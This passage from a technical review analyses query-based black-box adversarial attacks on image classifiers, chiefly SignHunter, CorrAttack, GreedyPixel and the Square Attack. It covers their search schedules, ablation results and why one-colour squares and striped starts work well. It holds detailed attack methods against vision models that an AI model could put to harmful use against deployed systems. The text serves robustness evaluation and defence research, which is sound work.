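*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, a simpler search through the same corners. The attack lists all input values in one long array and gives each a sign, for example all positive. It flips every sign at once, then the signs in each half of the array in turn, then each quarter, each eighth and so on, keeping each flip if the loss does not fall. Every flip takes one query, and the attack never ranks the candidates.

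A complete run on n input values takes between 2n and 4n flips, and if the loss is close to linear, the result is at least as good as the white-box FGSM step. Attacks on ImageNet never complete a run. With 10,000 queries, the attack finishes the levels down to chunks of 66 values and tests under a quarter of the chunks at the next level.

The chunks are runs of consecutive array entries, so the image regions they cover depend on how the software stores the image. The Inception v3 model in this test comes from TensorFlow, which normally stores the image row by row, with the three colours of each pixel together. The two halves are then the top and bottom of the image, and later levels split these into thinner horizontal bands. After about nine halvings, a chunk is shorter than one row. A chunk of 66 values is a strip 22 pixels long and one pixel high, with the same sign in all three colours.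 If the software instead stores one colour channel after another, the first half contains all of the red values and half of the green ones, and a 66-value chunk is a strip of 66 pixels in one colour.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe SignHunter as needing no prior about the data, but the order in which the pixels are stored acts as one. Neighbouring pixels in a row change together, while neighbours in a column are split into different groups early in the search. Shuffling the array before the attack would show how much this grouping contributes. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ask whether groups that follow the image's content would work better than equal-sized chunks.

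The experiments compared SignHunter with NES, the bandit attack and a sign-based relative of NES, using 1,000 images per dataset and a limit of 10,000 queries. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and both norms, SignHunter failed 3.8 times less often than the best of these attacks combined and used 2.5 times fewer queries, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. On ImageNet under the ℓ2 budget, however, the bandit attack was more efficient at success rates above about 35%. SignHunter always spreads an ℓ2 budget evenly over all input values, whereas the bandit attack can concentrate it where the gradient is large.

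Changing very large regions is enough to cause misclassification for some images. In 20 queries, the search can't reach blocks smaller than a sixteenth of the image. On an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples from several other networks, those 20 queries raised the error rate from 26.7% to 40.6% at ε = 0.0625. After 1,000 queries, the error rate was 90.8%.

### CorrAttack: predicting which block to change

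Parsimonious uses most of its queries to measure the gains of blocks. *CORRATTACK* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) needs fewer of these queries because it predicts the gains of untested blocks from those of tested ones. The prediction relies on neighbouring blocks having similar gains, and on a change to one block mainly affecting the gains of nearby blocks.

The attack predicts the gain from each block with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats unknown values as correlated random variables. The model represents each block by four numbers: its row, column, colour channel and a summary of its image content. From the gains measured so far, it estimates the gain of every other block, with an uncertainty that is small for blocks resembling tested ones. The attack then picks the block with the largest expected improvement over the best gain so far, which favours blocks with high estimates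 or high uncertainty.

On a 224-pixel image, the first level has 147 blocks, each 32 pixels wide, and the attack measures only about 3% of them, four or five, before it starts choosing which to change. The gain from changing a block depends on the current perturbation, so the attack discards old measurements and those near a block it has just changed. When no block seems likely to give a worthwhile improvement, the attack splits the blocks into smaller ones, down to 2 pixels wide.

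Huang and colleagues tested two versions. One changes a block by steps of 0.03 and uses two queries on each block it tries, one per sign. The other flips blocks between −ε and +ε, as Parsimonious does. The table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05. All success rates are above 99.7%, so the averages cover nearly the same images.

| Network | Parsimonious | CorrAttack, small steps | CorrAttack, flips |
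|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 365 | 389 | 130 |
| ResNet-50 | 432 | 419 | 150 |
| DenseNet-121 | 387 | 334 | 113 |

With small steps, prediction brings little or no gain over Parsimonious. Flips cut the queries to about a third, but part of that saving probably comes from the starting point rather than from prediction. The flip version starts from a random pattern with every block at +ε or −ε, and such patterns often fool a network immediately. The small-step version starts from the unmodified image, and Parsimonious starts from a uniform −ε.

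Targeted attacks are a cleaner test, because a random start helps them much less. Under a limit of 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, the flip version succeeded on 96.4% of images, averaging 2,531 queries, while Parsimonious succeeded on 64.9%, averaging 3,403. The prediction does seem to help when success depends more on the search. Against a network with adversarial training and built-in denoising, the lead was smaller, 79.2% to 73.4%. On Google's commercial image service, with only 10 images and 500 queries each, the flip version succeeded on eight images and Parsimonious on seven.

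### GreedyPixel: no blocks at all

GreedyPixel, a 2025 attack, searches single pixels instead of blocks. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for the three colour values, with one query each, and keeps the best combination only if the loss improves. It chooses the order of the pixels using a surrogate model, a different network whose weights the attacker knows. The attack computes the surrogate's gradient for the image, adds up the absolute values over the three colours at each pixel, and visits the pixels from the largest sum to the smallest. The surrogate affects only the order, because the signs come from queries to the target.

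On a 224 × 224 image, 20,000 queries reach only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or 5%. At ε = 4/255, the attack broke 60.0% of images on ResNet-50 and averaged 13,152 queries. Wang and colleagues also varied the order of the pixels:

| Order of pixels | Success on ResNet-50 within 20,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% |
| Gradient of a surrogate (three networks tried) | 57.6–60.0% |
| Gradient of ResNet-50 itself | 86.1% |

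The surrogate adds at most about five percentage points, so it's a weak substitute for a spatial prior. Even with the true gradient, the attack fails on 14% of images. With more queries, the success rate rose to 98.1% at 100,000. On CIFAR-10, where one pass over all pixels takes 8,192 queries, the attack succeeded on every image with an average of 1,997 queries.

The comparison did not include Parsimonious or the Square Attack, which changes squares that shrink as the attack goes on. Blocks do better in a rough comparison across different networks, where Parsimonious succeeded on 81.3% of images against Inception v3 with half the query limit and a smaller perturbation budget (0.01 against about 0.016).

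Wang and colleagues argue that a block search can't guarantee the best perturbation even with unlimited queries, because block patterns are only a subset of pixel patterns. This is correct for a fixed grid but does not apply to a search that keeps splitting its blocks down to single pixels. At 10,000 or 20,000 queries, neither kind of search comes close to trying all its options on ImageNet.

Changes to single pixels have the advantage of being hard to see. In a study with 30 participants, viewers judged 49 of 50 GreedyPixel images from ImageNet indistinguishable from the originals, against 43 of 50 for GFCS, an attack that also combines surrogate gradients with queries. For larger images, Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could use hierarchical pixel selection to reduce the number of queries.

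## Why does the Square Attack change squares of one colour?

The Square Attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues places a square of a single colour at a random position, queries the classifier once, and keeps the square if the loss improves. Unlike the Parsimonious attack, it does not measure gains on a fixed grid.

### One square per query

The attack is a random search over the corners of the ℓ∞ budget. It begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, which change every value by +ε or −ε, and then repeats these steps:

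1. Read the side length h from a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a position at random from all places where an h × h square fits inside the image.
3. Choose +ε or −ε for each colour channel by coin flip, which gives one of eight colours.
4. Replace the current perturbation inside the square with that colour and query the classifier.
5. Keep the change if the margin is lower than before. Otherwise, return to the previous image.

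The published version of step 4 adds +2ε or −2ε to every value of the perturbation in the square and clips the result to the budget. This has the same effect because every value is already +ε or −ε. The perturbation therefore stays at the edge of the budget, except at pixels so close to black or white that a change of ε would leave the allowed range.

Take the 4 × 4 gradient from the bandit example, which reads row by row (3, 1, −1, 0), (2, 2, 0, −3), (1, −1, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 3). Suppose that the loss is linear, the four starting stripes have the signs +, −, +, −, and the attack draws three 2 × 2 squares:

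| Query | Change | Loss above the clean image | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes | 4ε | Starting point |
| 2 | Top-left square to +ε | 10ε | Keep |
| 3 | Centre square to −ε | 2ε | Reject |
| 4 | Bottom-right square to +ε | 20ε | Keep |

These draws are lucky, but they show how a search without measurements can reach in four queries the result that took the greedy block search 11. The second query changed only two of the four pixels in its square because the other two were already at +ε.

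The attack can also place squares anywhere in the image. On a 224-pixel image, a 50-pixel square has 175 × 175 = 30,625 possible positions, whereas a fixed grid has room for only 16 such blocks per channel. Later squares can overwrite parts of earlier ones, correcting mistakes and leaving strips and corners narrower than any square the attack has tried.

### Squares that shrink

The schedule sets the share p of the image's pixels that one square covers. The side length h is the whole number closest to w·√p, where w is the width of the image. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, p starts at 5%. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p eight times:

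| After query | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side on a 224-pixel image | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

On ResNet-50, the attack took a median of 11 queries and an average of 73. It had therefore succeeded on half of the images by the time the squares first shrank from 50 to 35 pixels, and an attack of average length ended with 25-pixel squares. The attack used squares smaller than 18 pixels only on the hardest images.

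The code in Torchattacks, a library of attack implementations, has nine halvings, including one at query 500 that the published list omits. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, also gives nine halvings as the original schedule. With the extra halving, the squares are 13 pixels wide after 500 queries and 2 pixels wide at the end.

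The exact sizes of the squares matter little on standard networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the starting p from 1.25% to 40%, which makes the first squares 25 to 142 pixels wide. The attack still fooled ResNet-50 on every image, with an average below 140 queries and a median below 20. Wang tried two other schedules for halving p on the same type of network, and the attack averaged 92 and 74 queries, compared with 78 for the original schedule.

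### The version for an ℓ2 budget

Because all pixels share an ℓ2 budget, the attack has to move the perturbation around. It starts from a 5 × 5 grid of tiles scaled to length ε. At each step it picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length to strengthen the perturbation in the other, so the total length stays at ε.

The new pattern inside the strengthened window has two halves of opposite sign. Each half is strongest in the middle and fades towards its edges. In an 8-pixel window, the peak is about 37 times as strong as the weakest pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful ℓ2 perturbations tend to concentrate in a few places. The attack mixes the new pattern with what the window already contained.

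Sharing a sign across pixels helps here too. Giving every pixel of the pattern its own random sign raised the average on ResNet-50 from 616 to 1,050 queries and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%. A pattern with one peak instead of two averaged 650 queries, almost as few as the final design.

### The first argument: counting filter windows

The argument for squares over other shapes starts from the network's first convolutional layer, where each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under a small filter. If the attacker changes a limited number of pixels by at most ε each, an output can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute filter weights on the changed pixels. This limit is highest when the changed region covers the whole filter window.

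An a × b rectangle contains (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) complete windows of an s × s filter, provided both sides are at least s. Take 16 changed pixels and 3 × 3 filters:

- a 4 × 4 square contains 2 × 2 = 4 complete windows
- a 2 × 8 strip contains none, because it is narrower than the filter
- 16 pixels scattered over a large image almost certainly contain none

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a square or the nearest thing to it contains the most windows.

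The argument is weaker for the large squares that account for most of the attack's progress. With the 7 × 7 filters in ResNet-50's first layer, a 50 × 50 square contains 44 × 44 = 1,936 complete windows, and a 25 × 100 rectangle of the same area contains 1,786, only 8% fewer. Counting windows explains why thin strips and scattered pixels are poor updates, but it gives little reason to prefer a large square to a moderately long rectangle.

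In the experiments, the attack needed 93 queries on average with rectangles and 73 with squares. The rectangles differed from the squares in area as well as shape, because the researchers drew both sides of each rectangle at random. Their average area matched the square's, but the standard deviation was 1.7 times the mean. Some of the 20 extra queries may therefore be due to the variation in area.

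The argument also doesn't explain why each square has one colour. The limit on the output assumes that each pixel's change has the same sign as the filter weight above it, whereas in a square of one colour every pixel's change has the same sign. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has weights that add up to zero, so it responds only to the border of such a square.

The attack also works on networks without sliding filters. Javeri and colleagues ran it on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with a limit of 1,000 queries, and it succeeded on 97.9% of images.

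### The second argument: one sign for many pixels

A single colour helps because the first-order effect of an update is its inner product with the gradient. Suppose the gradient is piecewise constant, as tiled attacks assume. If a square lies inside a region where all the gradient entries have the same sign, an update that also uses one sign makes every pixel contribute in the same direction. With an independent sign for each pixel, most of the contributions cancel.

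If a perturbation has the same sign throughout a 2 × 2 square where every gradient entry is 1, the loss rises or falls by 8ε. With independent random signs, the average size of the change is 3ε. For a 50 × 50 square, the change is 5,000ε with a shared sign and averages about 80ε with independent signs.

For one colour channel of width w, with blocks of side h that each have a constant sign, Andriushchenko and colleagues derive the expected size of the change when the attack picks one block at random:

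- shared sign: 2ε · (h²/w²) · ‖g‖₁
- independent signs: at most 2ε · (h/w) · ‖g‖₂

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and ‖g‖₂ is its Euclidean length. If all entries have the same absolute value, ‖g‖₁ is w times ‖g‖₂, and using a shared sign is better by a factor of at least h.

Real gradients are not constant over 50 pixels, but the argument can be restated using the tiled cosine c_h, without assuming that they are. Compared with independent signs, a shared sign multiplies the typical change in the loss by h·c_h, the same factor by which tiles strengthen random noise. For a square 50 pixels wide, one colour therefore gives a larger typical change whenever c₅₀ is above 0.02.

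The argument also explains why the attack draws a separate sign for each colour channel. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used one sign for all three channels, so that every square was either lighter or darker, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 129. Gradients in different channels evidently differ in sign often enough that choosing among eight colours helps.

### A gradient that squares cannot detect

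Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a random search of this kind approaches a point where the gradient is zero, at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The proof ignores clipping, assumes a smooth loss, and requires updates that, on average, have a sizeable inner product with every possible gradient. The drawback of a shared sign is that squares of one colour do not meet this last condition.

The counterexample is a checkerboard gradient, with +1 where the row number k and column number l add up to an even number and −1 elsewhere. Any square with an even side length covers equally many entries of each sign, so the entries sum to zero. With an odd side length, all but one entry cancel, so the sum over a square 25 pixels wide is only 1/625 as large as it would be for a gradient of constant sign. Among the sizes in the schedule, only the final squares, 3 pixels wide, give a noticeable fraction,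 1/9.

Andriushchenko and colleagues print the pattern as (−1)^(kl), which does not cancel because kl is odd only when both k and l are odd. Every 2 × 2 square therefore has one −1 and three +1 entries, which sum to 2. The correct pattern is (−1)^(k+l), which sums to zero over every 2 × 2 square, and the conclusion still holds.

The proof covers squares whose pixels have independent signs, because any nonzero gradient correlates with some of them. In practice, that variant takes twice as many queries as single-colour squares. Single-colour squares miss the highest spatial frequencies, where strides and pooling leave grid patterns in the gradient. The smoothed-gradient test by Muzellec and colleagues suggests that an attacker loses little by ignoring these frequencies.

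### Locality and smoothness tested separately

A square of one colour is both local, because it changes one small region, and smooth, because neighbouring pixels in it change together. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these properties separately in an ablation study, removing parts of the attack one at a time. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images at ε = 0.05 and began every run with vertical stripes. One version of the attack changed as many pixels as the square would have, but at randomly scattered positions.

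| Positions of the changed pixels | Independent signs | One sign per colour channel |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 401 (median 48) | 339 (median 53) |
| In a square | 153 (median 15) | 73 (median 11) |

The main figures are average query counts, and they cover the same images because every variant broke every image. The gaps between variants are unlikely to be due to chance. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the final attack's average was 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2.

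With independent signs, gathering the pixels into a square cuts the average by a factor of 2.6. This is the effect of locality alone, because the squares contain pixel-level noise and so are not smooth. Sharing the sign within the square cuts the average by a further factor of 2.1, which is the effect of smoothness.

Sharing the sign among scattered pixels reduces the average number of queries by only a factor of 1.2 and doesn't reduce the median. This is expected from the gradient argument, because the gradient entries of scattered pixels need not agree in sign. If locality and sign-sharing worked independently, combining them would reduce queries by a factor of 3.1, but the actual factor is 5.5.

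The gradient argument explains why smoothness helps but not why locality does. To first order, noise on a square has the same expected effect as noise on the same number of scattered pixels. Locality may help by limiting the damage an update does to the existing pattern. Independent random signs erase, on average, whatever the changed pixels were contributing to the loss. Scattered pixels sample the whole image, so changing a scattered 5% of the pixels loses about 5% of what the attack has gained so far. A square covers one place, and in some places the existing pattern contributes nothing or lowers the loss, so overwriting it there does no harm or helps. The filter-window argument may also explain part of the benefit of locality.

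An experiment by Wang also favours local updates. The average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 78 with one square per step to 102 with four and 194 with 16. The total area of the squares probably grew with their number, so the test does not isolate the effect of spreading them out.

All the variants in the ablation started with the value of p that suits the final attack, and scattered pixels or noisy squares might do better with a different value. But the final attack stayed below 140 queries over a 32-fold range of p, so retuning would probably not close the gap between 401 and 73 queries.

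### Comparison with earlier attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their attack with the main alternatives on three ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query columns give the average, with the median in brackets.

| Attack | Failure, Inception v3 | Failure, ResNet-50 | Failure, VGG-16 | Queries, Inception v3 | Queries, ResNet-50 | Queries, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
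| Bandit attack | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 957 (218) | 727 (136) | 394 (36) |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | – | – | 722 (237) | – | – |
| CMA-ES, continuous tiles | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 630 (259) | 270 (143) | 219 (107) |
| Diagonal CMA, discrete tiles | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 424 (20) | 417 (20) | 211 (2) |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 471 (95) | 129 (39) | 95 (43) |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 197 (24) | 73 (11) | 31 (1) |

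The Square Attack has the lowest average number of queries in every comparison, and no attack fails less often, so the ranking does not depend on which images the averages cover. SignHunter is generally the next best and needs 1.8 to 3.1 times as many queries. The rows for Parsimonious and the two evolution strategies come from the original papers, which used different samples of images, so small differences from those rows mean little.

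Parsimonious, SignHunter and the discrete evolution strategy also search only the corners of the allowed perturbation region, so full use of the perturbation budget can't explain the Square Attack's lead over them. The starting stripes explain some of it, but with other starting patterns the attack still averaged at most 91 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 129 for SignHunter. Most of the lead must come from the attack's moves and from accepting each improvement immediately.

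Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, also test the same moves with a different optimiser. Their method pulls a group of candidate images towards an average weighted by their losses and adds random noise. On ResNet-50, it averaged 250 queries when it searched a fixed grid of 50 × 50 tiles and 96 when its noise consisted of random squares. The original random search was still better, averaging 73. Both the moves and the simple acceptance rule therefore contribute, though the square version probably also benefited from a better starting pattern.

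The advantage holds at smaller perturbation budgets. At ε = 4/255, where the perturbations are hard to see, the Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images on ResNet-50 and averaged 652 queries. GreedyPixel succeeded on only 60% at the same ε with twice the query limit.

Targeted attacks take far more queries, but the methods rank similarly under ℓ∞. With a limit of 100,000 queries on Inception v3, the Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 4,584 queries, compared with 6,662 for CMA-ES and 7,184 for Parsimonious. For targeted attacks, it replaces the margin loss with a loss that uses all the class scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected that, with the margin loss, the strongest competing class changes from step to step, so the updates partly cancel.

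The ℓ2 version of the Square Attack outperforms other attacks less consistently. It had the lowest failure rates in untargeted attacks, but in targeted attacks limited to 60,000 queries it failed on 33.5% of 200 images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack.

### Use in robustness evaluation

Researchers now use the Square Attack mainly to test defences, even when they have the network's weights. Some defences leave adversarial examples in place but make the gradient useless for finding them, which is called gradient masking. An attack that only compares losses at distant points can still find them.

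Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the Square Attack with PGD on an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy at 36.0%, while a single run of the Square Attack left it at 2.4%. Against a defence that averages the network's output over random points around the image, PGD left accuracy on ImageNet at 76.1% and the Square Attack left it at 0.4%.

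AutoAttack combines the Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses all four and describes the suite as a popular benchmark with fixed settings and a diverse set of attacks. Variants designed to save computation or strengthen the suite also keep the Square Attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops one of the gradient-based attacks as too weak, and *SDM* (2026) replaces another with a stronger one.

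Some evaluations of defences against query attacks use only the Square Attack. *BlackboxBench* ranks it first among random-search attacks, but the best score-based attack overall in that benchmark is MCG, which also uses surrogate models. *Dashed Line Defense* uses the Square Attack alone, citing *BlackboxBench* for the mistaken claim that it is the strongest score-based attack. The Square Attack is a sound choice for simulating an attacker who has no surrogate, but a defence that withstands it may still fail against one who does.

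### What later attacks improve

The schedule matters more against robust networks, which are harder to attack. AutoAttack starts with p = 80% and allows 5,000 queries, so the first square on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image is 29 pixels wide. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced hand-made schedules with two small neural networks that choose the size and colour of each square. The size depends on the number of queries so far and on how many recent squares improved the loss, so the attack can switch to smaller squares when large ones stop working. The researchers trained these networks on one CIFAR-10 classifier whose weights they knew, and then attacked others through queries alone. On CIFAR-10 networks, the learned schedules lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.6 percentage points more than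 the hand-made ones did. The improvement carried over to ImageNet.

RIBA improves on the Square Attack where random squares make slow progress. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reports an average of 2,069 queries for RIBA and 2,779 for the Square Attack. Over all images on that network, the Square Attack needs slightly fewer queries on average, 221 against 239. On ViT-B/16, RIBA has a lower median, 79 against 102, but a higher average, 311 against 204. On a CIFAR-10 network, RIBA's median and average are both lower, with an average of 107 against 147.

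*Superpixel Attack* (2025) uses regions based on the image's content, which, unlike squares, can follow the outlines in the image.

Always using the full budget is a drawback for an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compared the Square Attack with a general-purpose optimiser on 100 images from each of three datasets. The Square Attack succeeded on every image. The optimiser found much smaller perturbations on all three datasets but succeeded on fewer ImageNet images.

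## Why does the Square Attack start from stripes one pixel wide?

Each update in the Square Attack is smooth inside its square, but the first query independently gives each column of pixels one of eight colours at random (+ε or −ε in each channel). In each channel, about half of the columns therefore have the opposite sign to the column before them. On ResNet-50, this start beat every other starting pattern that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried, although by the reasoning behind tiles it should be a poor one.

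### Comparing starting patterns

The runs below belong to the same ablation study as the tests of locality and smoothness, and differ only in the first pattern.

| Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Independent signs at every pixel | 91 | 26 |

With vertical stripes, the average number of queries has a standard deviation of 2 across random seeds, and the median has a standard deviation of 1. If the other versions vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 queries in the average and 1.4 in the median. Vertical stripes beat horizontal ones by 10 queries in the average and 7 in the median, which is too large a gap to come from the attack's random draws. The one-query gap between the averages for squares and pixel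 noise could easily be chance. This ablation covers only ResNet-50, so the variation between seeds doesn't show whether the differences hold on other networks.

The starting pattern matters most on easy images. Starting from stripes instead of pixel noise cuts the median number of queries by more than half but the average by only a fifth. In the version of the attack that changes scattered pixels with independent signs, stripes cut the median from 132 queries to 48 but barely changed the average, which was 393 without stripes and 401 with them. Stripes therefore help even when the later updates are not squares, but they don't help on the images that take longest.

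The Square Attack needs a median of one query on VGG-16, so the stripes alone change the label on at least half of the images. This depends on a large perturbation budget. At ε = 4/255, less than a third of the usual 0.05, the median rises from 1 to 115 queries on VGG-16, from 11 to 213 on ResNet-50 and from 24 to 391 on Inception v3.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the stripes have almost no effect. The attack averaged 655 queries when it started from stripes, 660 from pixel noise and 616 from its usual grid of tiles, with a standard deviation of 12 between seeds. When the ℓ2 budget is spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, each value changes by only about a quarter as much as under the ℓ∞ budget, which is probably too little to fool the network in one query.

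Later attacks have mostly kept the stripes unchanged. The learned version by Yatsura and colleagues also starts from them. Roith and colleagues draw one striped image at random and hold it fixed while their optimiser searches for squares.

### Where the stripes' energy lies

The energy of a perturbation is the sum of its squared changes. All patterns made only of +ε and −ε have the same energy, but they differ in how it is spread over spatial frequencies. A vertical stripe pattern does not change from top to bottom, so all its energy lies at zero vertical frequency. From left to right it is white noise, with equal expected energy at every horizontal frequency. Its energy is therefore confined to 224 of the 50,176 frequency components of a 224×224 channel.

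The low-frequency subspace with r = 1/8 contains the 28 lowest frequencies in each direction. For the patterns below, the expected share of energy inside it is the share in the horizontal direction times the share in the vertical direction:

- pixel noise: 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, or about 1.6%
- vertical stripes: 1/8 × 1 = 12.5%
- random 8-pixel tiles: 0.78 × 0.78, or about 60%

The figure for tiles comes from the averaging filter H(f). In one direction, the energy of random tiles k pixels wide is proportional to k·H(f)², which averages 1 over all frequencies. The lowest eighth of the DCT frequencies runs from 0 to 1/16 of a cycle per pixel. For k = 8, the share of energy in that range is (1/8) × 8 times the average of H² there, which is just that average. H² is 1.00, 0.95, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.41 at five evenly spaced points from 0 to 1/16, and its average over the whole range is 0.78.

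Stripes have eight times as much low-frequency energy as pixel noise, but tiles only 3 pixels wide have slightly more than stripes, about 13% of their total energy. The other 87.5% of the stripes' energy lies at higher horizontal frequencies. Andriushchenko and colleagues accordingly treat the stripes as a high-frequency perturbation. They cite *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which found ordinary networks sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

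### Low-frequency energy does not explain the ranking

The extra low-frequency energy could explain why stripes beat pixel noise, but not why vertical stripes beat horizontal ones, which have exactly the same share. Squares more than a few pixels wide also made a worse start than stripes, even though they have more low-frequency energy.

The linear approximation of the loss has the same difficulty. If G_j is the sum of the gradient's entries in column j, random vertical stripes typically change the loss by ε·√(ΣG_j²), summed over all columns and channels. In the 4 × 4 gradient from the bandit example, the column totals are 6, 2, 2 and 2, so the typical change is √48·ε ≈ 6.9ε, which is no better than pixel noise and well below the 12ε from random 2 × 2 tiles. Stripes do better than pixel noise only if the gradient's entries tend to agree in sign from the top of the image to the bottom, which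 is a much stronger condition than agreement within a tile.

For real images, we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the gradient has equal power in every ring of frequencies, the same assumption that gave a tiled cosine of about 0.40 for 6-pixel tiles. A 224-pixel image has 112 rings. The ring at radius ρ contains about 2πρ waves, and the line of zero vertical frequency crosses it twice. Averaged over the rings, this line holds about 1.5% of the gradient's power, against 0.45% for white noise. To first order, random stripes should therefore change the loss about 1.8 times as much as pixel noise does, compared with about 2.4 times for 6-pixel tiles.

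The ablation did not include a regular grid of tiles, so it does not show whether one would beat the stripes. The discrete evolution strategy of Meunier and colleagues, which starts from random tiles, had a slightly lower median than the Square Attack on Inception v3 but a higher one on ResNet-50. The two attacks also search differently after the first query, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

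### Filters add up along a column

Stripes might do better than the linear estimate suggests because of how convolutional filters respond to them. For example, a 7 × 7 filter that detects vertical edges can have weights that vary from left to right but not from top to bottom. With vertical stripes, the seven pixels in each column of the filter all change the output in the same direction, while with pixel noise their effects partly cancel, so the typical output is √7 ≈ 2.6 times larger for stripes. The filter gives no response well inside a tile of one colour, because its weights sum to zero.

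Strong matches are also much more likely with stripes. The filter responds most when the signs of the seven columns match the signs of its weights. In one colour channel, a row of 224 random signs contains 218 windows of seven, each matching with probability 1/128, so the expected number of matches is 1.7. Each match extends down the whole image, so the filter gives the same strong response at every height. A 7 × 7 window of pixel noise matches with probability 1 in 2⁴⁹. Perfect matches are rare for a real filter, which covers three colour channels and so has 21 column signs to match, but stripes keep their advantage over pixel noise.

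The argument also covers dilated convolutions, in which a filter skips pixels between its weights, because the signs of any seven columns are independent, whether or not the columns are neighbours. On three networks with dilated convolutions, the Square Attack had medians of 12, 7 and 6 queries, close to the 11 on ResNet-50. These runs tested the complete attack, so they don't show how much of the speed comes from starting with stripes.

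Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, also assumed that the early layers of a convolutional network are sensitive to stripes. Their attack uses only predicted labels to find one perturbation that fools a network on most images. Each step changes pixels along a diagonal that wraps around the image, producing a texture of diagonal stripes. They report that it outperformed two universal attacks that use the network's hidden layers, though its update rule, which includes momentum, may explain part of the advantage.

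### Sensitivity to single waves

Tsuzuku and Sato's *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* gives a mathematical account of why regular patterns disturb convolutional networks. They first consider a stack of convolutional layers with stride 1, no activation functions, and padding that wraps around the image. The stack treats every position alike, so a wave of one frequency produces only waves of that frequency. Therefore, among all perturbations of a given length, a single wave with a suitable mix of colours changes the output most. This also holds with skip connections and normalisation layers. With a stride greater than 1 or average-pooling, the most damaging pattern combines a few waves that become identical when the layer skips the pixels in between.

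Real networks are not linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction by adding the same wave to every image. Their single Fourier attack tries many frequencies on a small batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most predictions. The table gives the share of predictions that changed at a budget of 10/255, with each range covering four convolutional networks.

| Dataset | Random noise | One wave |
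|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5–8% | 51–82% |
| ImageNet | 8–12% | 35–50% |

The ImageNet test used the same wave for all four networks. Replacing the wave with its sign, which turns it into a regular pattern of +ε and −ε, raised the range to 40–53%. With a purely horizontal frequency, this pattern would be regular vertical stripes. *Absum* (2019) proposes a training penalty that reduces this sensitivity.

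These results are partly consistent with starting from stripes. Stripes concentrate their energy in few waves, so each wave on the line of zero vertical frequency has an amplitude of about 0.09ε, 15 times its amplitude in pixel noise. A 3 × 3 filter that responds strongly to one wave also responds to waves of similar frequency, so the frequencies a network is sensitive to form regions in the frequency plane, which the stripes' line of frequencies can cross. On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato found that networks are most sensitive to middle frequencies, where stripes have far more energy than large tiles do. But their theory applies equally to waves in all directions, so it gives no reason to prefer vertical stripes to horizontal or diagonal ones.

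### Vertical or horizontal

Nobody has shown why vertical stripes work better than horizontal ones. Under the filter argument, the two should work equally well, because horizontal stripes affect horizontal-edge filters just as vertical stripes affect vertical-edge filters.

Some evidence suggests that networks treat the two axes differently. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* found that the internal responses of a trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were more consistent under left-right reflection than under top-bottom reflection. The gap was smaller in an untrained network, so training on photographs probably contributes to it.

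Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, measured how much a network's activations change when a striped test pattern turns slightly. Networks trained on ImageNet, including vision transformers, were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal. When they rotated all the training images by 45 degrees, the networks became more sensitive to diagonals but kept part of their preference for the two axes. The preference therefore comes partly from the photographs and partly from features of the architecture such as pooling on a rectangular grid. This might favour stripes along either axis over diagonal ones, but it does not favour vertical over horizontal.

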